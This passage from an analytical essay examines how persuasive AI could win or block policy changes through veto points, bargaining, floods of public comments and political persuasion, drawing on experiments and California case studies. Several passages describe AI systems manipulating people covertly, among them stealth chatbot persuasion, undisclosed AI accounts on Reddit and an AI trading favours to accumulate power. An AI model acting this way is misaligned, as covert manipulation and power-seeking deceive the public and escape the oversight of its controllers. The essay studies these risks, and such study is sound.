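| 2 | 4 to 3 | +1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 1 to 0 | +1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 9 | 3 to 4 | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

All three bodies now prefer the package to the status quo, though nobody has changed their mind about the right price for water. The winset was empty when proposals could only set a price, but it isn't when they can also include payments. The same method works for any price between 4 and 6, but below 4 the first body's gains are too small to compensate the other two.

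Payments can also move policy in a direction the persuader's client did not want. Suppose the third body needs revenue to repair pipes and loses 3 million dollars, rather than 1 million, for each dollar between the actual price and the price it prefers. Cutting the price to 5 dollars would cost it 3 million, while the others would gain only 2 million between them. Raising the price to 9 dollars would gain it 9 million and cost the others 3 million each. It could pay them 3.5 million each and still be 2 million better off. A market maker would therefore broker a deal among the three to raise the price, and residents, who hold no veto, would pay more for water.

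This is a small case of the Coase theorem, usually traced to Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will trade until they reach the arrangement worth most to them in total, whoever held the rights at the start. A veto is such a right. With free and perfect bargaining, it would determine who gets paid for a change, and it would block only changes that hurt the veto players more than they benefited everyone else.

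Real bargaining takes a lot of work, as Coase himself emphasised. People have to find each other, work out what everyone wants, draft terms and check that everyone keeps to them. AI could make much of this easier. Binder's market maker would do this work for whoever ran the AI, and people could also have their own AI agents compare offers and negotiate for them. If most vetoes survive only because the right deal is too hard to find, such agents would weaken them considerably.

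### Where bargains fail

Some vetoes survive because, when everyone must agree, each person can hold out for a larger share. Suppose a programme needs 70 clearances, like the one in Oakland, and would leave 100 million dollars to divide after compensating everyone who loses by it. If each clearance holder asks for just 2 million above their losses, the demands come to 140 million and the programme fails. Searching better for deals cannot fix this, because everyone already knows that a good deal exists.

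A hold-out's bargaining power depends on whether the buyer can do without them. Johnson usually needed only a majority, so a senator who asked for too much risked losing the favour to another senator. A neighbouring town with the only suitable reservoir site faces no such risk. An AI might find a second site or redesign the system to work without a reservoir, and even a credible threat to do so would lower the town's price.

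Private information makes the problem worse. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied trades in which the buyer and the seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether the trade is worthwhile. They proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money, because each side has a reason to misstate what the deal is worth. An AI that had learned people's true wishes from years of helping them could reduce that uncertainty, but their own AI agents would advise them not to reveal those wishes.

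Bargains also fail when nobody can enforce the promises. Workers at the city's water authority might accept automation in return for guaranteed jobs, but once the machines arrive, a strike would give them less leverage, and a new council may cancel the guarantee. Paying in advance or having a third party hold the money can solve part of this. Johnson's trades held because the same senators dealt with one another year after year, and anyone who cheated would have found few partners afterwards.

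Davidson and colleagues note that someone who seized power could replace even loyal supporters with AI. Those supporters can foresee this, so they have little reason to trust a promise to share power afterwards. AI therefore reduces the number of allies a ruler needs, but also gives the remaining ones a reason to refuse. They might still help if they failed to think that far ahead or feared what a rival would do to them.

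Bribery law rules out some trades. Most countries make it a crime to pay an official for an official decision, and in the United States an explicit exchange of campaign money for a vote can count as bribery. Legislators may still trade support on one bill for support on another. A city may compensate a town, move a reservoir or guarantee jobs, but a judge can't lawfully accept anything in exchange for a ruling. Market making should therefore work best on legislators, companies, unions and landowners. A group that is already planning a coup won't care about the law for its own sake, but the official it approaches might, and every offer adds another person who could report it.

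Rival AIs would affect how the gains from a deal are divided more than they would affect whether it happens. If the town's AI can work out what the reservoir site is worth to the city, the town will get a better price and the persuader a smaller cut, but the water system might still go ahead. Binder thinks competition could limit an AI's gains in this way, and that people might hope for a "guardian-angel AI" to judge complicated offers for them. But a slightly better AI would find better trades and could spend the proceeds on further advantages, until it had few serious competitors.

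Everyone who deals with a persuasive AI might be acting sensibly and still end up worse off. Suppose an AI offers a thousand people a deal worth 100 dollars to each, and every deal accepted adds to its power in a way that costs each of the thousand 1 dollar. Whatever the others do, anyone who accepts is 99 dollars better off than if they had refused. But if all accept, each gains 100 dollars and loses 1,000. Under the Coase theorem, they should pay one another to refuse, but a thousand people would find it much harder to reach that agreement than the AI would to make its separate deals. None of them can veto the deals the other 999 make.

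### One estimate of the odds

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (Forethought newsletter, November 2026), gives a rough estimate of how much a strong veto is worth against a group seeking power. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The routes through AI company leaders come to only about 8 percent, mainly because, in the author's view, a government can notice when a company in its own country is gaining too much power and is strong enough to intervene.

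These are one author's judgements, with wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The 23 percent also depends on the assumption. Someone who thought the assumption only 50 percent likely to hold would get 11 to 12 percent from these routes. The estimate excludes a misaligned AI working through human proxies, because it assumes that AI does what its controllers intend.

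The low figure for companies depends on governments acting in time. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) is less sure that governments could do so. Leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. The police and the army might then have to rely on one company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both. A commenter thought it much more likely that governments would take over AI companies, wholly or in part, which would concentrate power in the executive.

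Most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. In the second, the company doesn't have to overcome the government's veto, because the leader best placed to use it has joined the company's side.

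## The case that veto points give persuaders power to block

A city that wants a water system and a leader who wants more power both need something to change, so each refusal hinders them. A persuader who prefers the status quo can use the same refusals. Because the city needs every clearance, an opponent needs only one clearance holder to keep refusing.

### What one refusal is worth

Suppose a project must pass ten independent veto points, each with a 5 percent chance of stopping it. It has about a 60 percent chance of passing all ten. If an opponent's persuasion raises the chance of refusal at each point to 15 percent, the project's chance of passing all ten falls to about 20 percent. The opponent then stops the project about four times out of five, even though the project would pass any single veto point 85 percent of the time.

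The opponent can also choose where to argue.

| What persuasion achieves | Chance the project survives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| The builder makes one veto point certain to agree | 63% |
| The builder cuts the chance of refusal to 1% at all ten | 90% |
| The opponent raises the chance of refusal to 50% at one | 32% |
| The opponent raises the chance of refusal to 15% at all ten | 20% |
| The opponent makes one veto point certain to refuse | 0% |

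A builder who completely wins over one of ten veto players raises the chance of approval by only three percentage points, because the other nine can still refuse. An opponent needs only one refusal to block the proposal, and so can focus entirely on the official most likely to say no, while the builder needs all ten to agree.

Retries narrow the gap. If the builder gets three independent attempts at each veto point, the project gets through all of them 97 percent of the time, even when each attempt has a 15 percent chance of refusal. The gap is widest where a refusal is final or the builder can't wait. Opponents can often try again too, by appealing an approval or suing over it.

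Veto points favour whoever prefers the status quo, which means the opponents of regulation where no law yet restricts some use of AI. California's Senate Bill 11 would have required a consumer warning on AI tools that can create a digital replica of a person, with civil penalties for leaving it out, according to GovBuddy's *SB 11*. LegiScan's *CA SB11* records a floor vote of 38 to 0 in favour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. Two-thirds of each chamber could have overridden the veto, but the Senate let it stand the following March. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, count six major technology bills that Newsom vetoed that session, alongside many that he signed. The vetoes show that a persuader who won over the governor could have blocked these bills without persuading the legislature, though they don't show that anyone had won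 him over.

Once a law is in force, it becomes the status quo and the advantage shifts to its supporters. A company that wants it repealed must win over both chambers and the governor, while the law's supporters need only one of them to refuse.

### Twenty thousand comments in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules to move households from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set manufacturers a target of making heat pumps 30 percent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, and charged them a fee of 50 to 500 dollars on each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district received more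 than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. In June the board rejected them 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick to generate the opposition. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

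This campaign, which people often cite as a case of AI flooding a regulator, may not have used AI. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company had not used AI in it, though it offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules was highly sceptical of the denial.

It is also unclear how many of the comments were genuine. District staff contacted 172 of the people whose names appeared on them, and five replied. Two had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about the letters sent in their names. Five replies are so few that the true share of disowned letters could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if the people who replied were typical. Staff also found several messages from one CiviClick address that appeared to be from different people. But the company says it contacted more than half a million residents, and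 if 4 percent of them had agreed to send a letter, that would account for 20,000 letters.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced the decision, because most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had made the ultimate difference, but a consultant has an obvious reason to say so. The comments decided the outcome only if they changed at least two votes, because one more vote in favour would have produced a 6–6 tie. Neither news report names a board member who changed sides because of them.

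The board also had other reasons to say no. SoCalGas, the gas utility, had been objecting since at least October 2024, when it told members in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024) that the rules would place significant burdens on consumers. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed them. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and in the weeks before the vote a US attorney threatened to sue the district if it banned or penalised gas appliances. Any of these could have changed two votes. The comments may well have mattered, but nobody has shown that the rules would have passed without them.

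The opponents also did not stop the switch to heat pumps altogether. Their campaign helped defend the status quo against a fee, but in October 2026 the same board approved another $60 million in rebates for people who voluntarily replace gas heaters, according to *South Coast AQMD Boosts Funding for Heat Pump Rebate Program* (2026).

### When the rule is already law

Opponents of a similar rule around San Francisco had a harder task. The Bay Area Air District had already adopted the rule in 2023, so opponents had to persuade its board to act. Under the rule, anyone replacing a gas water heater from January 2027 would have needed one that emits no nitrogen oxides.

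Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the Bay Area Council, an advocacy group, paid a software company that uses AI to send the board at least 85 emails. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council campaigned against the rule, though neither would say what the money was for. At least ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the emails. According to the Sierra Club (2026), the emails went privately to board members, so supporters of the rule could not answer them at the time.

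District staff recommended a delay, and in November 2026 the board voted 16 to 1 to postpone the rule by a year and add exemptions. Up to half of owners replacing a heater will be able to avoid the switch, according to CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026).

The board seems to have responded to arguments about cost, which many real residents were also making, rather than to the number of messages. On numbers alone, the opponents should have lost outright. Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) lists 9,394 petition signatures, 10,000 phone calls and 1,262 personal messages in support of the rule. But the board granted exemptions that match particular practical objections. Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026) lists exemptions for low-income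 owners, homes without room for the new unit, and homes that would need more than 50 feet of new electrical line.

The results in the two districts fit the asymmetry. Opponents defeated Southern California's new rules entirely. The Bay Area's rule already existed, and it survived, though opponents won a delay and exemptions. The districts differ in many ways, so the comparison is not a clean test.

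### Planning objections and court filings

In England, neighbours can object to a planning application without hiring anyone, but finding a valid reason for refusal takes knowledge and time. A couple in Kent spent hundreds of hours, by their own estimate, opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. They then designed a service called Objector, which scans an application for possible grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches for the planning committee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 1159* (2026) cites Objector as a warning for California.

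English councils say they are receiving more AI-generated objections, according to *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, advice from PAS, a body that supports council planners. This is evidence about the volume of objections, but it doesn't show that councils now refuse more homes, and a rise in refusals could have other causes.

Some of these letters are poor. Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) mentions objections that cite court cases and appeal decisions that don't exist. If an officer spends some time checking the citation, the objection probably fails. If nobody checks, a committee could refuse an application for a reason with no basis in law. The same tools might also find a real breach of the council's own policy that neighbours would have missed. A letter pointing out that breach would be a legitimate objection, and it could do more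 to stop a project than many copies of a weak letter.

People without lawyers can also use AI to draft court filings. Here too, the workload can grow much more than the number of successful challenges. Suppose a court receives 1,000 challenges a year from such people, and 50 succeed. If AI doubled the number of challenges and 60 succeeded, the court would change only ten more decisions. The other 990 extra cases might still matter to a builder who is paying interest on a loan, because each can delay a project until a judge dismisses the case.

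### Blocking by congestion

A flood of submissions can stop a project without persuading anyone. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues call this problem "congested bureaucracy" in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*. Writing a comment, filing an appeal or requesting public records used to take effort, which kept submissions few enough for staff to read. AI removes most of that effort, but agencies often still have a legal duty to process whatever arrives.

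Suppose a permit office can process 100 submissions a week and receives 90. If AI raises that by a third, to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year, more than ten weeks' work. Everyone in the queue waits, including applicants whom nobody opposes.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the problem to road congestion. Each person who wants attention does better by submitting more, but when everyone does so, the whole channel slows down. None of the submissions has to be false or abusive, so training AI models to be honest and harmless would not solve the problem.

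After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many records requests to local election offices that some, such as Maricopa County's in Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. This is the main example that proponents give of a flooded office, and it did not involve AI. It is good evidence that a flood of requests can tie up an office, but it also shows that determined people could already create one. AI would make such floods easier to create and more common.

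Congestion also doesn't always favour the status quo. Some laws treat a permit as approved if the agency misses a deadline, and under those laws a flood could help the builder.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to protect themselves with complicated forms or paid priority channels. A company with a legal department could manage these more easily than a resident could. The barriers might remain after the overload ends, leaving well-funded persuaders with better access than before.

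### How well the defences work

The simplest defence is for agencies to judge submissions by their content, not by how many people sent them, though the legal rules on this differ between courts and agencies. This approach suits permit officers better than politicians, who have good reason to care how many voters are angry. South Coast's board consists of elected and appointed members, and the insiders who thought the emails had influenced it were referring to how many there were. Judging content also doesn't stop a single well-researched objection, which becomes more valuable when agencies ignore volume.

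Agencies can also check who is writing. South Coast's attempt got a 3 percent response rate and was inconclusive, and by March 2026 the district was considering a secure portal for comments. In a North Carolina case that also involved CiviClick, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. Officials can check a dozen emails this way, but hardly 20,000.

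California has since passed a law on the subject, which the governor signed in September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). Under the law, AI systems do not count as members of the public for the state's main laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send roughly as many as an ordinary person would.

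Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud. They had a point about its reach. If CiviClick's chief executive is right that the company used no AI, the new ban would not have covered the Southern California letters, regardless of how many were forged. The law also lets agencies use detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide. The Assembly committee says these tools detect AI-made audio, images and video, so they would be little help with emailed text.

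Even a good text detector would miss many fake letters if an agency received enough of them. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 genuine letters and 20,000 fake ones, and its detector catches 95 percent of the fakes but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the genuine letters. The agency would be left with 950 genuine letters and 1,000 fakes, and it would have rejected letters from 50 real people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that paraphrasing or light editing makes current detectors less reliable.

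The best results so far come from using AI to read submissions faster. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) describes PlanAI, a tool that the University of Liverpool developed with local planners and tried on three live consultations. It cut the time to summarise responses from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. The imaginary permit office, with its 120 submissions a week, would have no backlog if only reading took time. Britain's housing ministry (MHCLG) was running further pilots in 2026. According to its *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the aim is to reduce manual processing while officers keep making the decisions.

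A defence also has to be reliable as well as fast. A summary can leave out the one objection that matters, and a campaigner who knows that an AI will read the letters can tailor them to it. A fair test would mix some valid objections in with many weak ones and count how many of the valid ones the tool found. If it missed many, the council might approve a scheme it should have refused, and the objectors would have good grounds to go to court.

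Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would rather change how people take part. On some online platforms, participants vote on short statements instead of writing letters, and the software highlights statements that opposing groups both support. A government could also choose a panel of citizens at random, so that sending more letters would not win anyone a seat. Both methods need a reliable way to confirm participants are real people. The methods would probably give officials a better picture of public opinion, but an opponent who lost could still go to court unless the government also removed the right to sue.

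## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life

Winning or blocking a vote begins with changing somebody's mind. The best evidence that AI can do this comes from experiments with paid participants. Outside them, most people have no reason to start a conversation with a persuasive AI, and they can stop reading whenever they like.

### What happens when people agree to talk

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports probably the largest set of these experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The leading models raised agreement with their assigned position by about 9 to 12 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group. A conversation moved people 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word written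 message did.

In these experiments, giving the models information about a participant's views and background added only 0.43 points, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual. Two other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies change minds, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This took a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o, so a persuader may not need exclusive access to the best systems. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

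People move less when the subject is a candidate they already support or oppose. Lin and colleagues tested this in an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, published in Nature in 2025. After about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards him. The effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

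The effect on Trump voters was about four times that of an average political advertisement in 2016 and 2020, but the figure for advertisements came from earlier studies with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a closer comparison in two experiments with 19,145 people. They tested seven leading 2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and counted how many people supported a policy rather than how strongly they agreed with it. Conversations with the models raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the models moved about 14 percent of people and a campaign advertisement moved about 6 percent. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least,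 though Grok was still more persuasive than the human messages.

The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so some of the difference may come from longer exposure. Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction to use facts made some models slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

### Why the AI beat champion debaters

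Until recently, AI systems were about as persuasive as people. A 2025 review of seven earlier studies found no clear difference on average. The June 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, covering 18,978 conversations, found that AI was clearly more persuasive than every group of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
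| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good reasons to try hard. They chose the issues, could prepare for three weeks, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

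The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Among both human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims were more persuasive. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

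But a large number of claims may not be necessary. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its messages and removed about a third of its claims, with no detectable loss of effect. Telling it to avoid evidence and counterargument made it much less persuasive. The slowed-down AI in the debating experiment lost far more of its words, about four-fifths. Both results could be right if people need a fair number of relevant facts but not dozens of them.

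A three-minute limit on each speaker at a city council hearing would remove much of this advantage, at least during the hearing, but the advantage would remain if a planning officer accepted written submissions of any length.

### Pennies and months

To see whether people would also act, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

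The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the top of that range, the AI would have been less than twice as effective as the canvassers. Participants were also giving from a bonus they had only just received. Somebody who gives away 21 pence of a bonus may behave differently when a charity asks for £20 a month.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour. But conversations that change opinions don't always get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated and information-dense conversations did less to produce political action.

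Most of the change in opinion also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When researchers recontacted participants in the 2026 experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

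An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is still impressive for one short conversation with a stranger. But it matters a good deal whether a vote comes the next day or the next year. Maintaining public support for a water system through ten years of lawsuits would take many such conversations, or some reason for people to keep their new opinion.

### Eight weeks with a stealthy chatbot

Some people worry more about stealth persuasion, in which an AI that people use for other things quietly pushes an opinion, than about overt persuasion, which happens in a conversation openly about the issue. Kalla (2026) compared the two directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

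He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so researchers can use it to compare effects across questions. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 points for the overt conversation.

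The most likely explanation is attention. In an overt conversation, the participant thinks about the policy the whole time, asks questions and reads the answers. Someone who wants help with a cover letter may never mention economic policy, and will probably skim an aside about it. The 2025 experiments suggest that each additional factual claim is associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If so, an aside with three claims would move a reader by only about one point, even if they read it carefully.

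Concealment probably weakened the arguments as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot told to promote sponsored products got about 61 percent of participants to choose one. When the researchers labelled those products as sponsored and told participants about the promotion in advance, about 56 percent still did, a difference that could have been due to chance. When they instead told the chatbot to hide its intent, the figure fell to 41 percent. Participants were paying attention throughout, so inattention can't explain the drop. A chatbot hiding its intent has to avoid arguing forcefully, and it can hardly keep someone's attention on a policy for fifteen minutes without making the policy the subject of the conversation.

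Overt persuasion also had less time to fade, because the overt conversation came at the end, whereas some of the stealth arguments would have been weeks old. That doesn't seem enough to reverse the result. Even if only 40 percent of the overt effect survived a month, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the stealth effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overt conversation. This reasoning holds for people who never want to discuss politics with an AI. But other people ask chatbots about politics unprompted, and the result from overt conversations may be the better guide to how they respond.

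The evidence is mixed on whether warning people makes chatbots less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were persuaded less when they knew the chatbot intended to persuade them, though labelling it as AI made little difference. *Just the Facts* found that announcing the intent did not detectably reduce persuasion. The results may differ because people more readily discount a persuader on a policy question, where they expect an agenda, than on whether a conspiracy happened, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

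### AI persuasion in the wild

AI persuasion seems to have worked well in one covert test on the public. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, and some adopted invented identities. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that they were better at changing minds than about 98 percent of the forum's human users. The researchers had not asked for anyone's consent, and Reddit banned the accounts.

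But people go to ChangeMyView to have their opinions challenged. The accounts hid that they were AI, but they argued openly, in front of readers who had already agreed to listen. The experiment shows that AI can still persuade people outside a survey, as long as they are willing to have the argument.

Few voters reply to political chatbots. Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that 1.7 percent of the voters targeted by one campaign replied. In a Wisconsin court election, a group texted more than 1.1 million people and a little over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia candidate who used a chatbot, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted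 voters to feel that his campaign was listening.

A partner in Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave a higher figure, telling OPB that 5 to 10 percent of people respond (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026). But he also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 conversation per 100 messages. The figures could differ because some people may have received several messages, and the firm may not count a reply such as "stop" as a conversation.

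When researchers looked for people to talk politics with an AI, only 73 of 8,000 were willing, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in Science.

Tadepalli reports that campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and acknowledged that these had not worked very well. An AI-generated video may be cheaper to make, but it can't answer a viewer's questions, so it lacks what made chatbots persuasive in the experiments. It may also put people off, since research described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* found that voters trusted a video less when it carried a notice about AI.

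Covert influence operations look weaker still. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT to spread propaganda. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, so they might miss one that gained a real following without looking artificial. The first report also describes models much weaker than those of 2026. It is good evidence that AI doesn't give an audience to people who have none, but poor evidence of what a skilled organisation with an existing audience could do.

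### A million text messages

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and each stage goes as it did in the cases above.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Receive the text | 1,000,000 |
| Reply (1.7%) | 17,000 |
| Stay engaged (10–20% of those who reply) | 1,700–3,400 |
| Change their answer (21 percentage points) | about 360–710 |

These inputs come from different settings. The reply rate comes from one American campaign. Tadepalli says the engaged 10 to 20 percent of voters stay for an hour or more, while Vector Political's partner gives the same figure for people who exchange at least ten texts. The 21 points come from Kalla's experiment, which asked people about an economic policy. Voters who reply to a campaign may be unusually open-minded, or supporters who already agree. People who change their answer to a policy question also may not change their vote.

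The calculation still helps show how much lack of attention limits the result. If all million people had held the conversation, 210,000 would have changed their answer. Lack of attention cuts that number by a factor of about 300 to 600. Even a persuader who changed the mind of everyone who stayed engaged could win over no more than 3,400 people in a million.

A campaign that persuades few people can still be good value. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an earlier paper by Chen and other colleagues, which estimated that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. To beat $100 per persuaded voter, the campaign above would have to spend less than about 4 to 7 cents on each text and any conversation that followed. AI might then let a campaign persuade somewhat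 more people for the same money, which could decide a close race but would hardly give anyone control of a country.

Unlike the texting campaign, the company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to wait for replies. If stealth persuasion moves 1 percent of users over eight weeks, that is 10,000 people in every million, at least 14 times as many as the texting campaign converts. 虎嗅网 similarly argues that even a slight influence could add up if most people got their information through one AI platform. But the 1 percent estimate is uncertain, because an effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero with 3,160 people in three groups. A company that tried this would also need to keep it secret from its staff and from outside testers.

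Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds in the 2026 elections, the party using them should have done better than the polls predicted. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of AI advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

This is weak evidence because polls already include people persuaded before the pollsters called, and they miss by several points for many other reasons. Even 710 new votes from a million texts would be a shift of 0.07 percent, far too small to detect amid a four-point polling error. The Republicans might also have lost by more without their advertisements. Similarly, a surprise victory by a campaign that used AI wouldn't show that the AI had worked. A campaign could learn much more by randomly choosing which voters to text and comparing them with the rest.

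### Testing a prediction from 2025

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Teams of professional forecasters have not yet clearly lost to AI systems, but the trend suggests that they soon will. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished in a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in October 2026.

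The most direct test of persuasion is an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better whatever happened. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively.

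A professional salesperson might have done better, since an incentive isn't the same as training. The canvassers in the donation experiment were trained, and an AI was still better at getting people to give money. But giving to Save the Children isn't clearly against the interests of someone who cares about children and can spare 21 pence, and neither is choosing a sponsored product. In the commercial experiment, participants valued their choices at least as highly as people who had chosen without persuasion.

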